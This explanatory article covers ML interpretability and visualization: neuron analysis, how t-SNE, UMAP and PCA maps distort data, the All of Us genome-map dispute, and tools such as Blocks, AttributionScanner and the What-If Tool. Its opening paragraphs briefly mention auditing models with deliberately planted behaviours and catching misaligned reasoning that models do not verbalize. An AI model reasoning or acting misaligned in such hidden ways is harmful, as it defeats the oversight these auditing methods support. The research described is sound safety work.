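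Interventions confirm the part of a diagram that they test, but they cannot show that the diagram is complete. Nanda illustrates this problem with a deliberately absurd example, reported in Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons could have accurate labels, and a person reading the page for each neuron separately would find nothing wrong.

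*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team shifted over the past year from trying to explain whole models to working on narrower safety problems, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Researchers can test tools for these problems on models in which they have planted the behaviour, so they know the right answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such models with the same neuron before the training that planted the behaviour, and found that this helped an auditor uncover it. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

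## Maps of high-dimensional data

Analysts usually draw a map to see how a model treats a whole dataset, which examining neurons one at a time does not show. When an image classifier processes a photograph, the activations in one of its layers form a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the later layers use to classify the photograph. These numbers give the photograph a position in a space with one dimension per number, and photographs that the network treats alike lie close together. Analysts then project these positions onto a plane as dots, usually coloured by label.

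Someone who maps a classifier's animal photographs hopes to see a cluster for each kind of animal. A dot labelled "wolf" in the middle of the husky cluster may be a mislabelled photograph. If the husky and wolf clusters overlap, the network may be confusing the two. A dot far from all the others could be a corrupted file or an animal missing from the training data.

Analysts map training data for the same reasons. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), lists wrong labels and duplicated samples among the errors that maps have exposed. A map of research abstracts also revealed clusters of retracted papers. A strangely elongated shape can mean that someone left the sample numbers in the data as if they were a measurement. The statistician John Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated",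 and visualization makes such discoveries possible when nobody has set out to find the problem.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA map uses the first two directions as its axes. The earliest one that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. Larger shells tend to be longer, wider and taller, so a single axis for overall size captures most of the differences between them.

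Each PCA axis is a weighted sum of the original columns, and an analyst can look up the weights to see what the axis represents. But two axes may capture very little of the variance. They captured 49.1% of it in a dataset of mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% in 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia that a language model had turned into lists of 768 numbers. The PCA map of the paragraphs was a blur. Two dots that overlap on such a map may be far apart along an axis the map doesn't show.

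### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It is designed to keep neighbours together rather than preserve all distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out the calculation for n points in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space and eᵢⱼ is their distance on the plane.

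1. For each point i, turn its distances to the other points into shares that add up to 1: p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²), where k runs over every point except i.
2. Choose σᵢ, the width of the neighbourhood, separately for each point so that the shares match a setting called perplexity. This is roughly the number of neighbours that count. A point that gave equal shares to 30 others and nothing to the rest would have a perplexity of 30.
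3. Average the two directions to get one similarity for each pair: pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n.
4. Place the points on the plane and compute their similarities there with a different formula: qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹, where the sum covers all pairs of different points.
5. Move the points, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

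The formula in step 4 falls off more slowly with distance than the one in step 1, so points that were only moderately far apart can spread out on the plane, which has much less room than the original space. The divergence in step 5 penalizes separating two close neighbours much more heavily than drawing two distant points side by side.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then lays the graph out on the plane. In both UMAP and t-SNE, the points settle as if neighbours attracted one another and all points repelled one another. De Bodt and colleagues explain that the main difference is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter and leaves more empty space around them. In the Wikipedia data, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly,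 while t-SNE brought out smaller topics, such as individual countries.

### What survives on the plane

In this example, three photographs each of huskies, wolves and aeroplanes are represented as points, with each group evenly spaced along a line. The spacing is 1 unit between huskies, 10 units between wolves and 10 units between aeroplanes. The wolves are about 100 units from the huskies, and the aeroplanes are 10,000 units from both.

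The husky at the end of its line has neighbours at distances 1 and 2. With σ = 1, step 1 gives them shares of 0.82 and 0.18. The wolf at the end of its line has neighbours at distances 10 and 20. t-SNE chooses σ for each point, so the wolf gets σ = 10, and its neighbours' shares are again 0.82 and 0.18. Because the shares are the same even though the wolves are ten times as spread out, the two groups will appear about the same size on the map.

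The map also loses the distances between groups. A husky's share, measured from a wolf, is about exp(−50), which is effectively zero, and an aeroplane's is smaller still. The map might therefore put the aeroplanes closer to the huskies than the wolves are, depending mostly on where the points started. It does preserve the neighbours within each group. A PCA map of the same photographs would do the opposite, showing the aeroplanes at their true distance but squeezing the huskies and wolves into a hundredth of its width.

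| Property | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Which points are near neighbours | Roughly kept | Often lost |
| How spread out a cluster is | Lost | Kept if the two axes capture it |
| How far apart clusters are | Mostly lost | Kept if the two axes capture it |

De Bodt and colleagues applied six methods to four real datasets. They measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its ten nearest on the map, and how well distances on the map correlated with the original distances. t-SNE kept the most neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve every distance, had the highest distance correlations.

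Gradual change can also disappear in these maps. One of the four datasets followed primate brain tissue as it grew in the laboratory, so its cells should form a continuous path from young to old. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke the path into clusters.

### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Earlier mathematical work had shown that t-SNE displays clusters if the data contain round, well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues asked the reverse question, which readers of a map face: if the map shows clear clusters, how clear are they in the data?

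The silhouette score measures how clearly clusters are separated. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. A theorem shows that for any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction between 0 and 1, however small, there is a second dataset whose average score is that fraction of the first one's, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both at every perplexity.

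Adding the same constant C to every squared distance produces the second dataset. In step 1, this multiplies every term by exp(−C/2σ²). The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the similarities and the map do not change.

A point that is 1 unit from its own cluster and 2 units from the next has a score of 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to √101 and √104, or about 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to 0.015. One way to add 100 to every squared distance is to give each point its own new dimension and move it about 7.07 units along it, which adds 50 + 50 to the squared distance between any two points. In effect, each photograph gains a large feature that no other photograph shares, and these features don't affect the t-SNE map.

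t-SNE can find groups that random noise would otherwise hide, because noise spread over many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. But a map with a wide gap between huskies and wolves does not show whether the gap is wide in the network or tiny compared with the differences among the huskies.

The theorem does not mean that the clusters on a map are invented, because adding a constant leaves the order of every point's neighbours unchanged. The weak dataset still has the same groups, but they are fainter. The theorem also does not show how often ordinary data resemble the weak version. Bergam and colleagues got an almost identical map from a weak version of measurements of 2,638 blood cells, but they constructed that version deliberately. Many analysts also run PCA before t-SNE, which makes the match inexact, though Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps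 for clusters of very different strength. UMAP moved the clusters but kept them just as distinct.

The map also becomes unstable when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained very different maps. In another test, they added one point at the centre of 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA map. With 2,225 BBC news articles, each converted by a language model into a list of 1,024 numbers, they had to add 220 points to halve the map's silhouette score for the five news topics.

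t-SNE handles outliers worst of all. In step 1, every point's shares add up to 1, however remote the point is, so t-SNE has to draw it near something. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large datasets, no finished t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by a gap of more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. When they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. PCA is probably the better starting point for an analyst looking for outliers such as corrupted files or unfamiliar animals.

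### Why no flat map can be perfect

A better algorithm would not remove all these errors. The same three researchers asked in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (2025) how many dimensions a map needs to keep all neighbours closer than some distance r and all other pairs at least a set multiple of r apart.

In high-dimensional data, a point can have 1,000 neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. On a plane, at most five points can lie less than r from a centre while staying at least r from each other, so a flat map has no room for the other 995. Letting non-neighbours be somewhat closer than r makes room for more points, but still only a fixed number.

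Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few once there are enough points. The same holds for most patterns in which each point has only a few neighbours, and for many with clear clusters.

"Almost all" here means almost all possible patterns, most of which look random. Real data are not a random sample of these patterns, and some simple ones, such as a chain, a ring or a set of separate tight groups, fit easily on a plane. The proof also rules out only a perfect map, and a map that gets most neighbours right can still be useful. In practice, a reader should expect some neighbours on any map of a large dataset to be false.

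### The genome map

The most public dispute over a projection concerned people's genes, but maps of a model's classes can be misread in the same ways. In February 2024, *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (All of Us Research Program Genomics Investigators, 2024) described 245,388 genomes from volunteers across the United States. One panel of a figure was a UMAP map coloured by participants' self-reported race, and it appeared to show separate islands for different races. Another panel showed the mixture of ancestries in each person, but the islands got the attention.

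Ewan Birney, a geneticist, told *Nature*'s news team that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity are closely aligned with genetics. *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) reports that Alexander Bick, a co-author of the study, acknowledged that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) describes how people shared a UMAP figure online to support claims about "genetic racial groups".

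In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, the statistician Rafael Irizarry (2024) repeated the analysis on a similar public dataset. UMAP showed African Americans and Puerto Ricans as two distinct clusters, with some members of each group in the other's cluster. On a PCA map of the same genomes, both groups were spread out between Europeans and West Africans, with no clear break between them.

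PCA suits the study of mixed ancestry better than UMAP because ancestry combines additively. A child of parents from two populations has, on average, half of each parent's variants, and PCA places the child about halfway between the parents. UMAP may place the child inside one parent's cluster because it is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.

Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, later analysed 230,016 unrelated participants from the same programme with PCA and other standard methods. They found gradients instead of discrete clusters. They also calculated, from the genomes rather than from a plot, that 93.4% of the genetic variance lay within racial and ethnic groups.

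### How scientists use projections

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) looked at whether such misreadings are common. They counted 21,249 papers from 2013 to 2023 that cited a projection method, excluding papers in computer science, mathematics and engineering. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business.

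t-SNE was the most cited method, ahead of PCA and UMAP. But Cashman and colleagues conclude that scientists use PCA and similar linear methods much more than t-SNE or UMAP, while visual analytics tools favour the nonlinear ones. PCA is old enough that many users probably cite nobody for it. UMAP was among the top three methods only in biology and medicine.

Misinterpretation was common in the papers reviewed, especially when scientists described what a map looked like. Many also checked that a map showed the groups they already knew about, which reassured them about the data and the method, and then searched the same map for new groups. This check is weaker than it seems, because someone who tries several settings and keeps the map with the expected clusters has partly chosen the result. A t-SNE map that separates the known groups may still exaggerate the new ones.

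People's tastes probably make this worse. De Bodt and colleagues report that the few existing user studies found that people treat the methods as black boxes and prefer eye-catching maps, and that a map's visual appeal depends partly on how well it separates the classes.

### Checking a map

Quality measures compare a map with the original data. Trustworthiness falls when points that are close on the map were not neighbours originally, and continuity falls when original neighbours end up apart. Steadiness and Cohesiveness, which Hyeon Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2021, do the same for whole groups. Steadiness is low if clusters on the map are not clusters in the original data, and Cohesiveness is low if the map splits original clusters. Readers can therefore use Cohesiveness to check whether separate clusters on the map are really one group, and Steadiness to check whether a single cluster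 combines several groups.

The scores are easier to compare than to interpret, because researchers usually don't know the best score a flat map of a given dataset could reach. A score of 0.8 may therefore be excellent or poor. One part of a map can also be much more accurate than another, which a single score doesn't show.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose a check that comes before the drawing. Both t-SNE and UMAP first work out which points are neighbours and how strongly, and only then place them. For each point, precision is the share of its total connection strength that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of the other points with its label that it is connected to at all. Suppose a husky has connections of 0.5 and 0.3 to two other huskies and 0.2 to a wolf, and there are four other huskies in the data. Its precision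 is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5.

If precision is low for huskies and wolves, no arrangement of the dots is likely to separate them well, and the problem is in the settings, the labels or the network's representation. If precision and recall are high but the clusters do not appear, the problem is in the drawing step. The measures also help in choosing the number of neighbours, since a larger number tends to raise recall and lower precision. But they require labels for the expected groups, so they cannot confirm a cluster that nobody expected.

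Another remedy is to draw the map many times. UMAP and t-SNE usually involve random choices, and a single map doesn't show how much the result depends on them. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. Some maps hardly changed between runs, but others changed so much that the same data appeared to have more clusters in one run than in another.

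They lined up the runs and drew each point at its median position, which recovered the real clusters in one of the unstable datasets. They also tried five ways to show the variation:

- the median map, with colours for how far each point moves
- a row of maps ranging from typical to unusual
- an ellipse around each point's usual positions
- lines that trace each point's movement between runs
- a density map of all the runs together

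A stable map can still be wrong. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP repeatedly on a single round cloud of random points, and nearly every run showed the same dense and sparse patches, which were only chance features of that sample. Irizarry had earlier seen UMAP split 100 points from a single cloud into separate groups, but he drew new points for each test, and the picture changed each time. The two results are compatible because UMAP can consistently reproduce the chance features of one sample, and those features can differ in the next.

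Nylund and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much harm to the quality scores, while larger amounts blurred fine detail. They have not yet tested whether any of the five displays helps readers draw better conclusions. Repetition alone cannot reveal the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues proved, because every run starts from the same similarities.

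### A source of hypotheses

Critics have compared these maps to reading tea leaves, and some want scientists to give them up. De Bodt and colleagues defend them as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means. The 21 people who wrote the review include McInnes and other developers of projection software, so they are not neutral, but they set strict rules. They say analysts should not base definite statements about the data on a flat map, or run clustering or any other calculation on its coordinates, because the calculation would pick up the map's distortions. They add that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices but attract less criticism, perhaps because their output is less vivid.

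An analyst can often use a simple test to check what a map suggests about a model. If the husky and wolf clusters overlap, the analyst can count how often the network confuses the two on new photographs. If a wolf appears among the huskies, the analyst can look at that photograph. To check a gap between clusters, the analyst can measure it in the original lists of activations. The finding then no longer depends on the map, just as editing the watermark out of the horse photographs confirmed what a heatmap had suggested.

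Testing the patterns in a map does not reveal what the map fails to show. Someone who saw only the t-SNE map of the financial records would have had no reason to suspect the 50 frauds. De Bodt and colleagues recommend looking at several kinds of map with different settings, and colouring the points by other information, such as where and when each sample was collected. Each new view also increases the chance of seeing a pattern that is only a coincidence, so they ask researchers to report the other views they tried.

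## Interactive tools for inspecting, correcting and learning about models

An analyst who spots a suspicious photograph on a map may need several programs to check it, correct its label and retrain the network. This is slow, and many suspicions probably go unchecked. Visual analytics combines these steps on one screen with linked views, so selecting a cluster in one view highlights the same photographs in the others.

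The work goes round a loop:

1. Get an overview of the data or the model's results.
2. Select a group that looks odd.
3. Look at individual cases in detail.
4. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
5. Change the data or the model.
6. Measure the model again and compare the result with the old one.

Many tools support only the first four steps. Without the last one, nobody knows whether the hypothesis was any use.

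### A confusion matrix that led to a better network

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) used a tool called Blocks to inspect, learn about and correct ImageNet networks, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

The overview in Blocks is a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the photographs with that pair of classes, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and mistakes everywhere else. A matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells, and each gets about one pixel. Blocks leaves out the diagonal, which would otherwise obscure the mistakes, and can use a logarithmic colour scale to keep rare confusions visible.

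The order of the classes matters even more. When Alsallakh and colleagues put similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two large blocks, one for natural objects such as animals and plants, and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Smaller blocks appeared inside these because networks mostly confuse one kind of dog with another, or one kind of vehicle with another.

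An analyst can select a block to see its photographs, or look for neurons that respond to that group of classes. Blocks ranks the neurons by

R = Q₁(group) / Q₃(others)

where Q₁ is the lower quartile of a neuron's responses to photographs in the group and Q₃ is the upper quartile of its responses to all other photographs. Suppose three-quarters of the photographs of wheeled vehicles produce a response of at least 6, and three-quarters of the other photographs produce a response of at most 2. R is then 3, so the neuron is good at telling wheeled vehicles apart from everything else. In GoogLeNet, an early layer had no neuron that picked out wheeled vehicles specifically, but a later layer did.

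Alsallakh and colleagues then watched the matrix change while they trained AlexNet, an older network. The large blocks were visible after one pass through the training data, and the finer ones emerged later. This suggested that the early layers quickly learn to separate broad groups, while the later layers slowly learn the details. To check, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. The early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the final layer.

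They used this finding to change AlexNet. They added branches to its convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort the photographs into groups. There were only three broad groups at the first layer and more at later layers. After training, they removed the branches, so the final network was the same size as the original.

The new network misclassified 34.33% of the validation photographs, compared with 42.6% for standard AlexNet. The top-5 error, which is the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%.

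This is a large improvement, but its cause is less clear. Alsallakh and colleagues credit it entirely to the class hierarchy, though the branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, which might have helped however the classes were grouped. Training another network with random groups of classes would separate the two explanations.

It is also uncertain how much the visualization contributed. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so an engineer could have had the same idea without seeing the matrix. Blocks probably helped most in choosing which groups each layer should learn. The experiment compared only the two networks, so it doesn't show how well an engineer without Blocks would have done.

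The tool also exposed gaps in what the networks had learned. GoogLeNet often misclassified unripe strawberries, apparently because it relied on a neuron that detects red objects. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, precision fell by 60 percentage points for fruits and 67 for dishes of food. A developer could respond by collecting more varied training photographs.

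### Marking what a network should ignore

In Blocks, people changed the design of a network. People can also label a network's mistakes and leave the remaining work to software. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes this approach to finding shortcuts in image classifiers.

AttributionScanner groups images that a network treats alike into "slices". It uses Grad-CAM to find the important regions, UMAP to place the images on a plane and a clustering algorithm to group them. Each slice appears on screen as a tile containing a synthesized image of what the network seems to have used. One test of the tool used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can do well by relying on the background.

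Machine-learning experts started with the slice that had the lowest accuracy. Its tile and heatmaps showed water instead of birds, so they marked it as "spurious". They marked another slice as "core" because the network used the birds there. An algorithm then estimated how likely each of the other slices was to be spurious, based on how close it was to the marked ones, and the experts could overrule these estimates. Finally, the software added random noise to the highlighted regions in the spurious slices and retrained the network.

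Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy on normal photographs and on photographs with noise over either the regions that should matter or the regions that should not.

| Network | Normal photographs | Noise over irrelevant regions | Noise over relevant regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Retrained with experts' marks | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Retrained with estimated marks as well | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% |

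The original network performed equally well whichever regions the noise covered. After retraining, its performance dropped much more when the noise covered the relevant regions, as it should if the network relies on the bird.

In a second test, on a classifier that identifies grey hair in photographs of faces, retraining hardly changed overall accuracy (from 98.03% to 98.08%), but the noise tests did show a change. With the relevant regions covered, the original network did slightly better than with the irrelevant ones covered, whereas the retrained network did about two points worse.

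The evidence has several weak points. The experts already knew that Waterbirds contains a background shortcut, although they worked as if they didn't. Xuan and colleagues did not retrain a network with noise in randomly chosen slices, so part of the gain could come from training with noise in general. The software clusters on the coordinates of a two-dimensional UMAP map, which de Bodt and colleagues advise against. Ten experts who did not co-write the paper rated the tool highly, but none tried to find the same problems without it.

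### What other tools let people do

*The What-If Tool* (2019) presents a program of the same name for testing a model without access to its inner workings. Its main example uses census records to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. A scatterplot compares the scores that a neural network and a simpler linear model give to 500 people. Points far from the diagonal represent people on whom the models disagree.

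One such person has a capital gain of $3,411 from selling assets, and the neural network gives them a score of 0.336 for high income. When the user changes the gain to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991. The user can then ask for the most similar person whom the network classified as a high earner. Surprisingly, that person has no capital gain. A curve of the network's score against capital gains shows that the network associates a small gain with low income, while no gain or a large gain can go with high income. About 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains.

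The definition of "most similar" affects which person the user sees. For a number such as age, the tool divides the difference between two people by the standard deviation. For a category, it adds nothing if the two match, and otherwise adds the probability that two random people in the data would match. If two-thirds of the people are men, a difference in sex adds about 0.56. If two random people have the same occupation 10% of the time, a difference in occupation adds 0.1. The nearest high earner is therefore more likely to have a different job than a different sex, so a user looking for sex discrimination this way might miss it. A separate view compares error rates across groups, such as women of different races.

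The What-If Tool lets users edit a person's record without changing the model. This is useful for testing a hypothesis about the model, but a developer who wants to fix it needs a different tool.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) summarizes what a network has learned about a whole class. The tool runs a network on every ImageNet photograph of a class, such as white wolf, and counts which units respond most strongly and which connections influence them most. It then draws the most important units and connections as an attribution graph. Anthropic's graphs of the same name trace a single prompt, while Summit's combine over a thousand photographs.

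Summit showed that the network recognized tench, a kind of fish, partly through a unit that detects hands holding fish, presumably because anglers often photograph themselves with their catch. The network's high accuracy on ImageNet did not reveal this. Testing it on photographs of tench under water would show how much its accuracy depends on the hands.

The program explAIner, which Thilo Spinner and colleagues presented in 2019, is meant to support the whole process of understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it. It runs inside TensorBoard, a common tool for monitoring training, and offers several explanation methods. Nine people took part in its user study, which mainly collected their views of the workflow.

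Newer tools use language models to help with some steps. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a system for checking vision models. A user can type a description of a scene that the model might handle badly, and the software finds matching images by comparing numerical representations of the text. If the images fit, the user can save them as a group. GPT writes the keywords that describe each group, so a wrong keyword could mislead the user about the cause of the model's errors.

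Developers of language-model products have different questions, such as which prompt or model gives the best answers. *Lexara* (2026) presents a toolkit for comparing models and prompts in software that uses charts to answer questions about data. Six practitioners at a large technology company used it for two weeks on their own data and kept a daily log. This test was more realistic than an hour in a laboratory, but the designers had already consulted the same people while planning the tool.

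### Two surveys of the evidence

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined how well VIS4ML papers support their claims. From 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022, they kept 76 that explained how a tool could change a model or its data and included some form of evaluation. They sampled 52 of these and spent two to three hours on each. The sample included Blocks, Summit and the What-If Tool.

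Every paper validated its work with case studies, typically stories in which someone explores a model and notices something. About two-thirds also asked users for their opinions. Only 8 measured how well users performed.

In 27 of the 52 papers, someone made a change after using the tool. An expert user did so in 15 of these, and the researchers did so in their own examples in the other 12. Another 15 papers described changes that someone could make, and 10 described none. Only 19 of the 52 described or quantified how a change affected the model or the rest of the pipeline.

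Subramonyam and Hullman argue that a successful case study shows that a tool can help at least once, not that it helps on average. Researchers may also design a tool around patterns they already know from a dataset, then count it as a success when those patterns appear. Papers seldom reported how long it took to find their examples. A tool that reveals a fault every few minutes is far more useful than one that reveals a single fault in six months, but the two could produce identical case studies.

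Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. They coded 184 papers from the IEEE VIS conference between 2016 and 2025, recording what each tool displayed, what users could do with it and what they changed. They say their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning.

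| | Subramonyam and Hullman | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 52 | 184 |
| Period | 2010–2022 | 2016–2025 |
| Source | Several visualization venues | IEEE VIS only |
| Concrete action | 52% | 60.3% in the tool, 12.5% outside it |
| Only a possible action | 29% | 12% |
| No action | 19% | 15.2% |
| Effect described or quantified | 37% | Not recorded |

The higher share of concrete actions in the newer survey doesn't show that the field has improved, because the two teams chose their papers and defined actions differently. Xing and colleagues also studied how people's knowledge gets into a model, while Subramonyam and Hullman studied whether the evidence matched the claims.

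Correcting data through a visualization does not necessarily improve the model. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes a map of clothes from online shops, coloured by category, on which an expert can find and relabel items that seem to be in the wrong group. Relabelling helps only if the new labels are right and a model trained on them does better on other photographs. Some items may look out of place only because the map distorts the data.

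None of Xing and colleagues' 24 categories records whether a model improved. A paper would count as reporting a concrete action even if an analyst changed a setting and accuracy fell. Their data are good evidence that researchers have built many tools that let people change models, and two coders agreed on about 94% of the codes in a check of 41 papers. But the data don't support the claim of "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of these tools.

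Most of the 33 papers outside Subramonyam and Hullman's count of 19 didn't report a result, so the count doesn't show that their tools failed. Some tools aim only to explain. In one example from Summit, an analyst confirms that a network tells black bears from brown bears by their colour, as people do, which is useful to know but gives no reason to change the network. The 19 papers don't prove that visualization caused an improvement, because a before-and-after comparison has no group that worked without the tool.

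The kind of change people make is shifting too. Xing and colleagues found that adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that control training, was the most common action in development work. Before 2022, users of these tools almost never gave instructions in ordinary language. Since then, many tools have let people revise a prompt to improve the output of a finished model. IEEE VIS's *How should VIS4ML Redefine Itself in the Rapid Evolution of AI?* (2023) announced a panel on what such changes mean for the field. Because a prompt takes little effort to change, it should now be easier to evaluate a tool by comparing results with and without it.

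### Why human input might help

Xing and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect benefits, based on a cost-benefit measure that Min Chen, who co-wrote the survey, developed with the economist Amos Golan. In this account, building a model is a search through a huge number of possible models. Choosing a decision tree or a neural network rules out most of them, and choosing the size of the network rules out more. Changing the training data or the learning rate changes the path of the search. A person with relevant knowledge can avoid paths that an algorithm would have to try.

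The measure is

(alphabet compression − potential distortion) / cost

The alphabet is the set of possibilities that remain. Compression is how much a step reduces their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of possibility i. Distortion is the error the step may introduce, for example by ruling out the best model. Cost can be time, money or computing power.

Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely settings, so the entropy is 10 bits. An analyst studies some charts and narrows the settings to 32, which lowers the entropy to 5 bits, a compression of 5 bits. If the distortion is 2 bits and the work took three hours, the result is (5 − 2) / 3 = 1 bit per hour.

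Now suppose an automatic search takes one hour and narrows the settings only to 64, a compression of 4 bits, with a distortion of 1 bit. The result is 3 bits per hour, which is better than the analyst's. With other numbers the analyst would do better, so the formula describes how human input could help but doesn't predict that it will.

The argument for charts is that summary statistics leave out too much information. Two classifiers can both be 90% accurate even if one's mistakes are spread evenly across classes and the other's are all on huskies. A confusion matrix shows the difference and is far quicker to read than a list of every prediction. Xing and colleagues assume that looking at a plot takes about as much effort as reading statistics. That seems optimistic for complicated displays, because even data scientists misread simple attribution charts.

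Xing and colleagues use the theory to interpret their survey, but they did not measure compression, distortion or cost in the papers they coded. Gary Tam and colleagues had earlier estimated how much human knowledge went into two models, which shows that researchers can at least attempt such measurements.

A proper test would compare analysts using a visual tool, analysts using ordinary statistics and code, and an automatic search working alone. Each would have the same unfamiliar datasets, amount of time and computing budget, and researchers would evaluate the final models on unseen data. If the theory is right, visual tools should help most when average scores hide a pattern that a person can recognize, such as a model's reliance on image backgrounds.

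To estimate distortion, the researchers could choose a problem small enough to try every setting and see how often analysts ruled out the best ones. They should also include analysts who did not help design the tool. Such experiments are expensive, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between a person and the software, though comparing whole groups avoids that problem. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, which grew out of a workshop, lists evaluating the parts and evaluating the combination as separate open problems.

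### Tools that teach how models work

Other interactive tools are for people who want to know how a type of model works in general. They don't explain why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant, but they can give people the background to understand other explanations.

GAN Lab teaches generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to tell the fakes from real data. The learner trains both in a web browser and watches the fake points move towards the real ones. The points are two-dimensional, so GAN Lab can plot them without the distortions of a projection, though data in practice have many more dimensions. CNN Explainer, a similar tool for image classifiers, connects an overview of the network to the arithmetic of a filter sliding across a picture. Subramonyam and Hullman note that the evaluations of both tools examined how well beginners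 grasped the concepts, unlike those in most of the papers they surveyed.

Interactive articles put such graphics inside a written explanation. Examples from the VISxAI workshop include an introduction to k-means clustering, an exploration of what language models have learned, and an experiment that reduces the memory of an AI agent playing the video game *Doom*. The workshop's call for submissions doesn't require authors to test what readers learn from their articles.

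Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that such articles still limit readers, who mostly follow a fixed story and have to scroll between the overview and the details. Their tool, *Transformer Explainer*, runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the user's browser. Users type a sentence and see its tokens flow through the model as coloured bands, from the input to the probabilities for the next token. They can open any step to see the calculation.

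They can also change settings such as temperature, which people often describe as a control for creativity. The model gives each possible next token a score sᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they are 0.88 and 0.12, and at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.38. A higher temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more likely. Moving a slider and watching the bars change makes this clear without the formula.

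Cho and colleagues tested whether people learn more from Transformer Explainer than from ordinary materials. They recruited adults online who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned each to the tool, a popular blog post or a series of videos from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. The final sample had 90 people. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without the materials.

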